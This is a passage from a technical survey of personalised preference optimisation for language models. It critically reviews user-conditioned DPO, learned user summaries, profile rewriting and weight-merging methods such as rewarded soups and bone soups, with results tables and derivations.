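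| Offsets, $\alpha=1$ | 92.4 | 95.2 | 93.5 | 54.9 |

Conditioning on the user helped both the majority and the minority, because pooled training had compromised between their preferences. It made no difference for new workers, as expected. Setting $\alpha$ to 1, which drops the term for an unknown user, raised accuracy on known workers by 2.5 points but made accuracy on new workers fluctuate wildly during training.

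The weak result with two components is odd, because two should be enough to represent a population with exactly two tastes. Li and colleagues attribute the gain from five components to greater flexibility, but the extra components may instead have made the embeddings easier to train.

These workers supplied about 2,300 training comparisons each. In a second run with 40 workers, the 30 additional ones averaged about 490 each, and accuracy with individual offsets was 93.0 per cent. Neither result shows how well P-DPO would do with only two to eight choices per person, as in one of VPL's language datasets.

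The researchers then had the policy summarise 50 posts for each worker. For the majority, it wrote significantly longer summaries than the model had before preference training. For each of the three minority workers, every summary was empty because the policy produced the end-of-text token immediately.

### Is an empty summary the right answer?

Li and colleagues argue that an empty summary is the correct output for a simulated minority worker. This worker picks the shorter summary with probability 1, which the Bradley-Terry model can produce only if the reward gap is infinite. The shortest possible response, one with zero words, then has the highest reward. Since the training data contained no empty summaries, they take the model's empty summaries as evidence that it "correctly extrapolated beyond the training data".

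The argument is valid for the simulated reward, but it depends on applying the simulation's rule to a case the comparisons never covered. Suppose one worker wants as few words as possible and another wants a summary of 15 words. If every summary in the data has at least 15 words, both workers always pick the shorter one, so their comparisons are identical. Yet an empty summary would satisfy the first worker and be useless to the second. A real person who always picks the shorter of two summaries is probably more like the second.

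The KL penalty does not rule this out, because it is bounded. Moving all the probability onto one response incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the reference policy writes an empty summary once in a million attempts, the penalty at $\beta=0.5$, the value in this experiment, is about 6.9. Moving all the probability onto that summary gives a better objective value than keeping the reference policy if the summary's reward exceeds the reference policy's average by more than 6.9. When choices are perfectly consistent, the rewards have no upper limit. In practice, the gaps between rewards stop growing only when training ends, here after two passes through the data.

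DPO also never evaluates what the policy writes during training. The loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset, so nothing directly limits the probability of an empty one. Plausibly, the network learned to make the end-of-text token more likely everywhere, which favours shorter summaries, and this change carried over to the first position. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical comparison of preference-learning methods, notes that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for responses that the reference policy seldom writes. These presumably include empty summaries.

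So a user whose choices never vary gives P-DPO a direction but no stopping point. Several changes could supply one.

- Some noise in the choices makes the best gap finite. If the workers had picked the longer summary one time in twenty, the best-fitting gap for a pair would be $\log 19$, or about 2.9. At $\beta=0.5$, training would multiply the odds of the shorter summary against the longer one by about 360, which is large but not unlimited.
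- A different loss can set a finite target. Li and colleagues write out a personalised version of identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap between the log-ratios instead of an ever larger one, but they don't test it.
- A stronger penalty can make rare responses more expensive. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) replaces DPO's KL term with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself instead of its logarithm. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the resulting algorithm is provably robust to over-optimisation, unlike standard DPO.

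None of these shows how short the user wants a summary to be. To show that, the data must include comparisons in which the user rejects a very short summary.

### Six opposite profiles

The second experiment covers more varied preferences, treating six preference profiles, which form three opposite pairs, as six users. GPT-4 had labelled between 8,200 and 9,400 comparisons for each profile, following a one-sentence description of the preference. Li and colleagues trained Tulu-7B, an instruction-following model, on 90 per cent of these comparisons without showing it the descriptions. GPT-4 then used the same descriptions to judge the responses to 50 new instructions. The table gives P-DPO's win rates.

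| What the simulated user wants | Against ordinary DPO | Against the untrained model, told the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enough for an elementary school pupil | 95.9 | 73.5 |
| Only a PhD student could understand it | 86.7 | 74.4 |
| Concise | 100 | 90.5 |
| Very informative | 63.0 | 48.0 |
| Friendly and funny | 100 | 59.1 |
| Unfriendly | 100 | 76.0 |
| Mean | 90.9 | 70.2 |

Ordinary DPO is a weak baseline here because opposite profiles appear in equal numbers, so much of the pooled training signal cancels out. P-DPO's mean win rate over the original Tulu model was 88.9 per cent, almost the same as its win rate over ordinary DPO. The result still shows that user embeddings can change what a model writes, which the language experiments with VPL did not test.

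The last column is harder to interpret because P-DPO beat the model that is told the preference, which Li and colleagues call an "oracle" and whose performance they describe as the best that P-DPO aims for. The oracle's performance is therefore not an upper limit. The oracle had a description of the preference but no preference training, whereas P-DPO had learned from thousands of examples of what GPT-4 picks under that description, and GPT-4 was also the judge. A model trained by DPO with the description in its prompt would be a fairer comparison, since it would separate the effect of the embedding from that of the training.

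### Ratings from real people

For the third experiment, the researchers used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and rated the responses of various language models. The training set has about 6,400 comparisons, so the average user contributed only a handful. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All the trained models received the users' demographics and stated preferences as text, so P-DPO could outperform ordinary DPO only by learning something else from the users' choices.

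GPT-4o played the part of each user and judged 76 samples from 20 people. P-DPO beat ordinary DPO 64.5 per cent of the time with individual offsets, 61.8 per cent with ten components and 65.8 per cent with a hundred. P-DPO won 60 to 62 per cent of comparisons with the responses users originally picked, while ordinary DPO won 42 per cent.

These results are weaker than they look, partly because Li and colleagues count a tie as a win for both sides and don't report the number of ties. In its best result, P-DPO won or tied on 50 of 76 samples, so if 24 were ties, each model won 26. Each percentage also has a standard error of five to six points from random sampling, even before accounting for the fact that samples from the same person are related.

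A more basic problem is that ten of the 20 people weren't in the training data. For them, P-DPO used the generic embedding and the same text as ordinary DPO. Any advantage on their samples must come from something other than learning their individual preferences, perhaps the extra trainable vectors. The reported win rates combine these people with the ten who were in the training data.

Li and colleagues also tried P-DPO without the users' text. It won 51.3 per cent of comparisons with ordinary DPO on the original 76 samples, but 65.4 per cent on a larger set of 256 samples from 70 people. The larger test deserves more weight, though the gap between the two results suggests caution about all the figures.

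There is also reason to expect smaller gains on PRISM than in the first two experiments. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so ordinary DPO can learn which style suits which kind of prompt. In the simulations, users with opposite preferences had the same kinds of prompt, and only the embedding distinguished them. With real users, the embedding adds only information that is missing from the prompt and the profile. When Kirk and colleagues had 530 of the original participants judge a P-DPO model, its advantage over pooled training was marginal.

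### Which comparisons move the policy towards the user?

P-DPO assumes that recorded comparisons are available. Often developers have only texts that the user has written, such as reviews or abstracts, and must construct the pairs themselves. They sample several candidate responses from the model and label one the winner and another the loser. The existing methods DICE and CoPE use the candidates with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* that this choice ignores whether the user would like either candidate.

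Their alternative, GAP-DPO, starts with a *utility* $q(y)$ that measures how well a candidate suits the user. In the experiments, this is the ROUGE score, which measures word overlap between the candidate and what the user actually wrote. They then work out how much one DPO step on a given pair would raise the policy's expected utility. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser, and let $z$ be the difference between their implicit rewards. The calculation has three steps.

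1. DPO moves the parameters in the direction $\beta\,\sigma(-z)(g^+-g^-)$.
2. If the policy is still close to the one that produced the candidates, $q^+g^++q^-g^-$ is a rough estimate, from these two samples, of the direction that raises utility fastest.
3. The inner product of the two directions estimates the improvement. If $g^+$ and $g^-$ have about the same length and are nearly orthogonal, it is proportional to

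$$\sigma(-z)\,(q^+-q^-).$$

GAP-DPO computes this score for every pair of candidates and trains on the pair with the highest score. The first factor is larger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly, or ranks correctly by only a small margin. The second is larger for pairs whose candidates differ more in how well they suit the user. For example, a pair with a utility gap of 0.30 that the model ranks correctly, with $z=2$, scores 0.036. A pair with half that gap that the model ranks wrongly, with $z=-1$, scores 0.11, so GAP-DPO chooses it over the first pair.

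Orthogonality is a strong assumption for the gradients of two responses to the same prompt, since the responses may share many words. If the gradients have equal length but overlap, the improvement shrinks by a factor that depends on the overlap. Its sign stays correct, but the score can overrate pairs of similar responses. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that picking a pair from a pool biases the estimate of the utility gradient, and claim only a local improvement.

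They tested the method with Llama 2 7B on the 50 users with enough history in each of four writing tasks, with ten candidates per prompt. The policy's prompt included examples of the user's earlier writing. The table shows held-out ROUGE-1 scores, which measure the overlap in single words with the user's own text.

| Training | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
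| Supervised, one shared model | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| Supervised, One PEFT Per User | 0.375 | 0.460 | 0.227 | 0.339 |
| DPO, user's text against a random sample | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| DPO, pairs from CoPE | 0.236 | 0.392 | 0.112 | 0.341 |
| DPO, pairs from DICE | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| DPO, largest utility gap | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| GAP-DPO, full score | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

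The choice of pairs matters. When the user's own text was the winner and a random sample was the loser, DPO did worse than the supervised model it started from on three of the four tasks. One likely reason is that the two texts differ in many ways unrelated to the user, such as human versus machine phrasing. On book reviews, replacing the random sample with another user's real review raised DPO's score from 0.332 to 0.360, which fits this explanation.

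Jin and colleagues report an average ROUGE-1 gain of 13.1 per cent over the best competing method, but the gain calculated from their published scores is about 11 per cent. Most of the gain comes from the utility gap alone. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ adds very little except on headlines, perhaps because DPO's own gradient already contains the same weight. Selecting pairs once worked about as well as selecting new ones after every pass through the data.

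The main weakness of the evaluation is that ROUGE is used both to select the training pairs and to score the results. The test items are new, but only GAP-DPO was trained towards ROUGE. On METEOR, a related measure that also accepts synonyms, GAP-DPO scored 0.299 on book reviews, below the 0.314 of DPO with random samples. GPT-5 rated GAP-DPO's abstracts closest to the originals on average, but it judged only five examples. Word overlap may also miss much of what a reader values, since a reply can suit someone without resembling anything they would write.

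GAP-DPO also loses some of DPO's simplicity because it needs a score for every candidate. The score is easy to obtain when the user has already written a text for the same prompt. No such text exists for an ordinary chatbot question, so the developer would need a personalised reward model to choose the pairs.

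## How is a policy trained to read a user's profile or past choices?

The simplest way to condition a language model on a user is to put a profile or a record of past choices in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. How well the model uses this text depends on its earlier training, which may not have rewarded it for inferring one person's preferences. A developer can train the policy to do this by pairing a user's text with a new comparison by the same user and making the response the user picked more likely. As with a user latent, when the training users disagree, the policy has to use this text to fit their choices.

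### Past choices in the prompt

Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, train a policy $\pi(y|x,H)$. The *history* $H$ lists earlier prompts from one user, each with the response they picked and the one they rejected. The loss is that of DPO, averaged over groups of users with the same tastes:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l),\,H\sim D_u}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x,H)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x,H)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

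This is P-DPO's loss with a history $H$ in place of the user embedding. Training updates only the policy, using another choice by the same user as the signal. The policy needs no further training for a new user, because the system adds each of the user's choices to $H$ as they make it.

The two users from the earlier example show what such a policy should learn. User 1 picks A over C 88 per cent of the time, and user 2 does so 12 per cent of the time. If both are equally common, a policy with an empty history should match the pooled one and predict a 50 per cent chance of picking A over C. After one pick of A, the person is probably user 1, and the best prediction rises to 79 per cent. After two picks it is 87 per cent. The gap between the implicit rewards of A and C grows from 0 to 1.3 to 1.9, approaching user 1's true gap of 2.

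Once deployed, the policy itself writes the pairs of responses that the user compares, so the ideal objective would also reward it for writing informative pairs. Lau and colleagues replace the policy's pairs with pairs from the reference policy, which lets them train on recorded data, and argue that the KL penalty keeps the two policies close. This substitution removes any incentive to write informative pairs. The approximation may also get worse as the policy adapts, since a choice between two responses that both suit the user reveals little.

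The experiment used a toy problem instead of a language model. A small transformer chose among four actions for simulated users from three groups, each with its own fixed ranking of the actions. Rewards rose over 15 rounds of feedback and exceeded those of personalised soups, a method that averages separately trained policies, even for a user whose rewards mixed those of the three groups. But the test questions came from the training set, and telling three fixed rankings apart takes very few comparisons.

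### Few-shot preference optimisation

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, apply the same idea to a language model, Llama 3.2 3B. (FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimisation.) The prompt contains four or eight of a user's past choices, and training draws a new sample of them each time it returns to that user. A supervised stage first makes the preferred responses more likely. The second stage uses the IPO loss,

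$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x,H)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x,H)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

whose fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$, is 100 at the recommended $\beta$ of 0.005. That sounds enormous, but it is spread over responses of around 250 words.

Singh and colleagues judged that no public dataset of real preferences was suitable, so they generated more than a million comparisons by synthetic users. For their main task, Roleplay, the process has five steps.

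1. A language model writes 1,500 personas from combinations of age, gender and location.
2. GPT-4o writes questions. Anyone might ask some of them, while others depend on a trait, such as an older person's question about retirement.
3. Several models answer each question from different viewpoints. One answer to a question about learning to cook might recommend videos, and another a class.
4. GPT-4o picks the response that the persona would prefer. If the persona doesn't settle the matter, it picks at random and adds a detail to the persona that would justify the pick.
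5. The labelling model goes through the comparisons again with the finished persona, and the researchers discard any whose label changes when the two responses swap places.

The fourth step stops a persona from preferring vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. It reduced the entropy of the labels from 0.64 nats to 0.13 (a coin toss has 0.69). Real people are probably less consistent than these personas.

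A language model that had read the persona then compared each method's responses with those of the original Llama model.

| Method | What it receives about the user | Win rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | Past choices | 62.8 |
| Prompting, no training | Past choices | 63.2 |
| VPL | Latent inferred from choices | 67.3 |
| Pooled IPO | Nothing | 72.4 |
| FSPO | Past choices | 82.6 |
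| FSPO, describing the user first | Past choices | 90.3 |
| Prompting, no training | The true persona | 90.9 |

FSPO clearly beats prompting with the same kind of information. Pooled IPO, which uses no information about the user, achieves about two thirds of FSPO's gain over a 50 per cent win rate, so much of FSPO's win rate reflects preference training in general. FSPO had a higher win rate than pooled IPO only when given all eight choices. With one, two and four choices, it won 65.7, 69.3 and 72.1 per cent of comparisons.

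Training matters less when the difference between users is obvious. On a task that asks for explanations suited to one of five education levels, prompting with past choices won 92.4 per cent of comparisons, while FSPO won 97.8 per cent.

In the variant that describes the user first, the policy writes a description from the user's past choices, then answers using both the description and the choices. Singh and colleagues train the description step on pairs of descriptions, preferring the one closer in meaning to the user's true persona, which they know only because the users are synthetic. They call prompting with the true persona an upper bound, although a policy trained to use that persona might do better. The near-tie also suggests that a rough description was enough for this judge, since eight answers to a fixed set of questions have only 256 possible patterns, too few to tell 1,500 personas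 apart.

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people, who labelled some pairs and judged responses to 11 new questions. FSPO won 68.2 per cent of comparisons with the original model and 72.3 per cent of those with a supervised model trained on the same data. This is valuable evidence that training on synthetic users can prepare a policy for real ones. But neither comparison model had received pooled preference training, which did so well in the simulation, and neither had seen the person's choices in its prompt, so the study can't show how much of the preference for FSPO came from personalisation. The researchers also matched the responses for length, format and number of viewpoints, and used only questions that resembled requests for recommendations.

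### Training a model to write the profile

A list of past choices takes up space in the prompt, and much of it concerns topics the user isn't asking about now. A summary is shorter, but someone has to decide what to include. One approach is to keep whatever helps predict the user's behaviour. *RLPF* (2024) trains a summariser by reinforcement learning, rewarding summaries that lead to accurate predictions. PLUS, the method in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025), extends this to predicting the user's preferences.

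PLUS trains two models together. A summariser reads the user's history $c$ and writes a summary $z$, and a reward model scores responses given $z$. The reward model learns from the user's choices in the usual way. The summariser is rewarded, once the summary is complete, with

$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big).$$

If the summary leads the reward model to give the user's actual pick a probability of 0.9, the summariser's reward is −0.11. If the summary is useless and the probability stays at 0.5, the reward is −0.69. Nobody has to write example summaries or define what makes a summary good. Training alternates between the two models, so each adjusts to the other.

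On the Pets data, an untrained summariser described a cat lover as someone who values affectionate and playful pets, which doesn't help in choosing between cats and dogs. The trained summariser wrote that the user wanted to hear about cats and not dogs. The table shows the percentage of UltraFeedback-P choices that a small reward model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, predicted correctly.

| What the reward model receives | Two user types | Four user types |
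|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 58.1 | 53.5 |
| VPL latent | 58.4 | 54.2 |
| Past choices in full | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| Summary, untrained summariser | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| Summary, PLUS | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| The user's true preference, stated | 69.1 | 70.6 |

With two types, the learned summary was as useful as the truth, but with four it was much less useful. VPL does much worse here than in its own paper, so differences in the data or set-up may explain part of PLUS's lead. A stronger summariser didn't remove the need for training, as a larger reward model using summaries from GPT-4o reached only 59.3 and 60.8 per cent accuracy. PLUS can also work from ordinary conversations, in which the user never compares two responses, with accuracy of 68.3 and 62.5 per cent.

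Results on real people were weaker. On PRISM, PLUS predicted 62.9 per cent of known users' choices, against 59.8 for a pooled reward model, and it did poorly on unseen users. Singh and colleagues report 82.8 per cent for FSPO on PRISM, against 61.7 for pooled IPO. The two papers use different models and set-ups, but a 20-point difference between PLUS and FSPO on such difficult data needs independent replication.

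PLUS doesn't train the policy that answers the user. Nam and colleagues instead gave the summaries to an unchanged GPT-4o, whose responses for 308 unseen users beat its default responses 72 per cent of the time. The only judge was another reward model, conditioned on what users had said they wanted in a survey. Giving GPT-4o someone else's summary would be a useful control, because any extra instructions might change its style in ways that raise the reward model's scores. To train the policy as well, a developer can put the summary in P-DPO's loss, as *POPI* does.

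### When a profile makes things worse

More information about the user doesn't necessarily help. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each with a list of points that the person asking wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covered these points and one that avoided them. A reward model passes if it scores the first response higher. Human annotators rated both responses highly for general quality, though those that avoided the points scored somewhat lower.

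Ma and colleagues found that existing reward models, given no information about the user, reached at most 75.9 per cent accuracy in any of three subject areas. Accuracy fell when they added a profile of the user's most relevant past questions. They attribute the fall to the models' training, in which the models learned to score a response to a prompt but never had to work out a user's current needs from past questions.

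They recovered the lost performance by training a *planner*, a model that reads the profile and the current question and predicts the list of points. The planner is trained on the true lists for other questions. Reward models given the planner's list did about as well as they did without a profile, and often better. Given the true list, Gemini-3-Flash scored between 97.8 and 99.1 per cent. These scores are less impressive because the same model had written the responses from the same lists, but they do show that the difficulty lies in inferring what the user wants.

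Training the reward model itself gave mixed results. Adding a summary of the user improved accuracy in 12 of 15 cases with Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 5 of 15 with Llama-3.2-3B. The highest accuracy in all three subject areas came from a 3B model without the summary. (Some of the models labelled as having no profile did receive other context about the user, which blurs the comparison.)

All this concerns reward models, and a reward model's accuracy is only loosely related to the quality of the policy it trains. Ma and colleagues used six reward models, without profiles, to train a small policy by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. They claim that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will affect a policy. But the rank correlation was only 0.37, which is weak evidence with six models, and the least accurate reward model produced the second-best policy.

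### Rewriting a profile for the task

The planner works because it turns a general profile into something specific to the question. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar without changing any model's parameters. Its system, AlignXada, learns written instructions for rewriting profiles, one set for each kind of task.

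A model called the refiner shortens each profile according to the current instructions, and a second model uses the shortened profile to answer 20 example questions. The system scores the answers and compiles a report on the failures. A third model, the meta learner, reads the report and revises the instructions. After five rounds, the system keeps the version of the instructions that did best on a separate set of users. This is "verbal" reinforcement learning because the feedback and the instructions being improved are both text.

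Liu and colleagues tested three answering models on 13 tasks. Replacing the full profile with a rewritten one raised scores in 33 of the 39 combinations, and the average change over all 39 was a gain of 3.8 points. The rewritten profiles were less than a quarter as long. Selecting excerpts that matched the question lowered scores by 3.5 points on average, perhaps because relevant preferences often share no words with the question.

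The benchmark favours the method because each profile combines the histories of two people from different datasets, so much of it is irrelevant. On the original datasets, the average gains were 1.3 and 1.7 points. With five examples per round instead of 20, the rewritten profiles did slightly worse than the full ones.

An audit found that the original profiles supported 97.5 per cent of the claims in the rewritten ones, so the refiner rarely added unsupported claims. But the original profiles contained only 34 per cent of the preferences needed to answer the questions. Rewriting can't restore the missing preferences, so training the summariser, as PLUS does, matters more than editing the profiles afterwards.

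### Text or vectors?

Users can read a written profile. Nam and colleagues suggest showing people their summaries and letting them edit or remove details, which they couldn't do with a 512-number latent. Different models can also easily use the same text. GPT-4o used summaries written by a much smaller model, whereas Cho and Cheong's latents needed a new input network for a second model. Written summaries may also generalise better. After training on users who preferred cats or dogs, PLUS predicted 94 per cent of choices between birds and rabbits, while VPL did no better than chance.

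Vectors, on the other hand, can be trained to encode tastes that a user may not be able to name, such as a liking for a certain rhythm or degree of bluntness, if these help predict the user's choices. Nam and colleagues suspect that compressing a history into a fixed-length vector loses information, but their results don't establish this, because posterior collapse would explain VPL's poor scores equally well.

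Letting users read and correct their profiles gives them control over the policy only if it follows the new text. None of these experiments changed one line of a profile to see whether the responses changed to match. In FSPO's two-step variant, the policy still sees the past choices alongside its description of the user, so it could keep following those choices after the user corrects the description. In P-DPO, the policy could likewise follow the embedding when it disagrees with the text. A developer who wants users' corrections to take priority could train on examples in which the correction conflicts with the older evidence and the preferred response follows the correction.

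## How are the weights of separately trained policies merged for one user?

A user latent or a profile changes what a single policy reads. Weight merging instead averages the parameters of several experts, each trained for one objective from a shared starting model, in proportions that suit the user. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, introduced this method for models trained by reinforcement learning. If $\theta_i$ is the complete list of expert $i$'s parameters, the merged model is

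$$\theta(\lambda)=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

With merge coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, every parameter of the merged model is 0.7 times the first expert's value plus 0.3 times the second's. The merged model has the same architecture as a single expert and takes no longer to run.

The more direct alternative is multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a new policy on the user's weighted reward, $\sum_i w_i r_i$, where the $w_i$ are the reward weights. This needs a training run for every set of weights. Varying the weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs for two objectives and 66 for three. Rewarded soups need only one run per objective, because developers choose the merging coefficients after training. If they can measure the user's reward, they can try many coefficients on a few prompts and keep the best. Otherwise, they can set the coefficients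 equal to the reward weights, $\lambda=w$.

### Why would an average of two networks work?

Neural networks are non-linear, so the midpoint between two good sets of parameters could easily be a network that writes nonsense. *Linear mode connectivity* is the property that rules this out. Rame and colleagues state it as a working hypothesis. Writing $r_k(\theta)$ for the average reward $k$ that a model with parameters $\theta$ earns, they suppose that for every reward and every choice of coefficients

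$$r_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_i\lambda_i\,r_k(\theta_i).$$

Under the first hypothesis, if one expert scores 10 for brevity and another scores 4, their equal merge must score at least 7. This is a modest requirement, since picking one of the two experts at random for each prompt would also score 7 on average. A second, stronger hypothesis is that the merges trace out the Pareto front, so that no other model from the same training procedure beats a merge on one reward without losing on another.

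To test both hypotheses, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B experts on news and Reddit summaries, Stack Exchange answers, film reviews and general assistance, usually with two reward models per task. The merges always scored above the straight line between the experts, as the first hypothesis requires. To test the second, they compared the merges with a series of multi-objective runs on the two summary tasks, measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Merging did slightly worse on news (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit (1.176 against 1.186). The two methods tied in image captioning.

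The rule $\lambda=w$ also came close to the best available coefficients, but that test used a captioning model and two measures of word overlap. In most of the language tasks, both reward models scored whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in design and training. Such rewards seldom conflict, so the experiments provide little evidence about users who want opposite things.

Rame and colleagues attribute the success to the experts' parameters staying close together, which makes averaging the parameters nearly equivalent to averaging the predictions. They also prove that both hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified case where each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters and the rewards' curvatures share the same axes.

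The explanation also suggests when merging should fail. Networks trained from scratch, without a shared pre-trained start, aren't linearly connected. Experts that drift far apart during training lose the approximation that justifies averaging them. And even a perfect Pareto front guarantees the best policy only for users whose reward is a weighted sum of the experts' rewards. (Merging did improve on both experts for some captioning measures that weren't such a sum.)

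### Six opposed preferences

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, tested merging on preferences that do conflict. They used the same three pairs of preferences as the P-DPO experiment described earlier: simple or expert-level, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. Each simulated user holds one preference from each pair, which gives eight combinations.

The researchers began with Tulu-7B and 10,000 prompts. A larger Tulu model wrote candidate responses, and GPT-4 labelled which of two responses better fitted a given preference. They then trained one expert policy per preference and, for each user, merged the weights of the three experts that matched the user's preferences. The main baseline, prompted multi-objective training, was a single policy trained on all eight combinations of preferences. It received the user's three preferences in its prompt and was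 trained to maximise the average of the three rewards.

GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared responses to 50 prompts. They judged each pair of responses on the user's three preferences separately, and the response that won on more preferences won overall. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five, in per cent and excluding ties.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
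|---|---|---|
| Original model, no preferences given | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| Original model, preferences in the prompt | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| Supervised training on preferred responses | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| Prompted multi-objective training | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| Personalised soups | 55.2 | 55.3 |

GPT-4 ranked merging first, while the human judges ranked multi-objective training first. In direct comparisons, merging beat multi-objective training 53.0 per cent of the time according to GPT-4 but only 43.8 per cent according to the humans. Eight combinations and 50 prompts give at most 400 comparisons, so GPT-4's figure has a standard error of at least 2.5 points and is compatible with a tie. The evidence for the human preference is stronger, but still limited. Both methods were trained on GPT-4's labels, so using GPT-4 as a judge doesn't obviously favour either.

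Merging did this well without any training on combinations of preferences, an advantage that grows with the number of preferences. For ten pairs of opposed preferences, merging would need 20 experts, while multi-objective training would have to cover 1,024 combinations. Jang and colleagues also point out that adding a preference means training one more expert, without changing the others.

Merging may still work poorly when objectives conflict, because training on them moves the experts' parameters apart. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, warn that the averaged model can then do badly on every objective. They pause training every $m$ steps, merge the experts, and restart each one from the merged model, which keeps the experts from drifting far apart. If all the objectives are used throughout training, merging after every step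 amounts to training on the combined reward, while merging only at the end gives rewarded soups.

Ghari and colleagues prove a bound on how far the result falls short of the optimum. The bound is tighter when the objectives agree more, but it requires convex losses, which they acknowledge language models may not have. Their method also requires the reward weights to be fixed before training because it uses them at each merge. A user with different weights would need a new training run, so the method loses the main advantage of rewarded soups.

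### Training the experts on mixed rewards

Even when the experts stay close, the reward weights may be the wrong merge coefficients. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show this with a model that has only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The first expert is at $(1,1)$ and the second at $(3,-1)$. The best point for a user who cares equally about both rewards is $(2,-0.6)$, but averaging the experts' weights equally gives $(2,0)$. The merge gets $x$ right because the two rewards fall off equally fast in that direction. In the $y$ direction, the second reward falls off four times as fast as the first, so the best $y$ is much closer to the second expert's.

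Better coefficients improve the merged policy but cannot make it optimal, because every merge lies on the line between the experts, $x+y=2$, and the best point is not on that line.

| Parameters | $x$ | $y$ | Average of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 2 | −0.60 | −2.60 |
| Equal merge of the two experts | 2 | 0 | −3.50 |
| Best merge of the two experts (0.29 and 0.71) | 2.43 | −0.43 | −2.86 |
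| Equal merge of two models trained on mixed rewards | 2 | −0.58 | −2.60 |

The last row is the idea behind bone soups. Instead of training each model on one reward, developers train it on a mixture in which one reward dominates. In the example, one model's reward is $0.6r_1+0.4r_2$ and the other's is $0.4r_1+0.6r_2$. In general, with $n$ objectives, model $i$ gives a share $b$ to objective $i$ and splits the rest equally among the others. Collecting these shares in a matrix $B$, with one column per model, the coefficients for a user with reward weights $w$ are

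$$\lambda=B^{-1}w.$$

This method combines the models so that their mixed rewards add up to the user's own reward. If $b=0.7$ and the user's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25, because $0.75\times0.7+0.25\times0.3=0.6$. Rewarded soups are the special case $b=1$.

For users with extreme tastes, the formula produces negative coefficients. In the example above, where $b=0.6$, a user who cares only about the first reward gets coefficients of 3 and −2, which lead to the point $(1,0.06)$ and a reward of −0.87. The ordinary expert for that reward scores 0, the maximum. In this example, mixing the rewards helps users with moderate tastes but hurts those with extreme ones.

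Xie and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B and the smaller T5-large. They chose $b$ from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after trial runs a fifth of the full length. The table gives the *hypervolume*, the area of reward combinations that the merges match or beat, so larger is better.

| Objectives traded off | Rewarded soups | Bone soups |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 |
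| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Factual and relevant answers | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Complete and relevant answers | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factual and complete answers | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Bone soups did better in all six cases, but mixing the training rewards may not explain the whole gain. Xie and colleagues also pushed the merged model further in the direction training had moved it, by an amount they tuned on separate data. The coefficient formula matters too, since merging the models trained on mixed rewards with $\lambda=w$ gave worse results than ordinary rewarded soups on factual and complete answers.

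Reward models and GPT-4 scored the outputs of bone soups, and the paper acknowledges that no people judged them. Bone soups are also less modular than rewarded soups. Every model's training reward includes every objective, so adding a new objective means retraining all the models.

### Averaging factors or averaging products

Developers often train experts as adapters of the kind described earlier, known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Expert $t$'s matrix is $W_t=W_0+\gamma B_tA_t$, where $W_0$ is the original matrix, $B_t$ and $A_t$ are now the expert's two thin matrices, or factors, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. "Averaging the experts" could then mean either of two operations:

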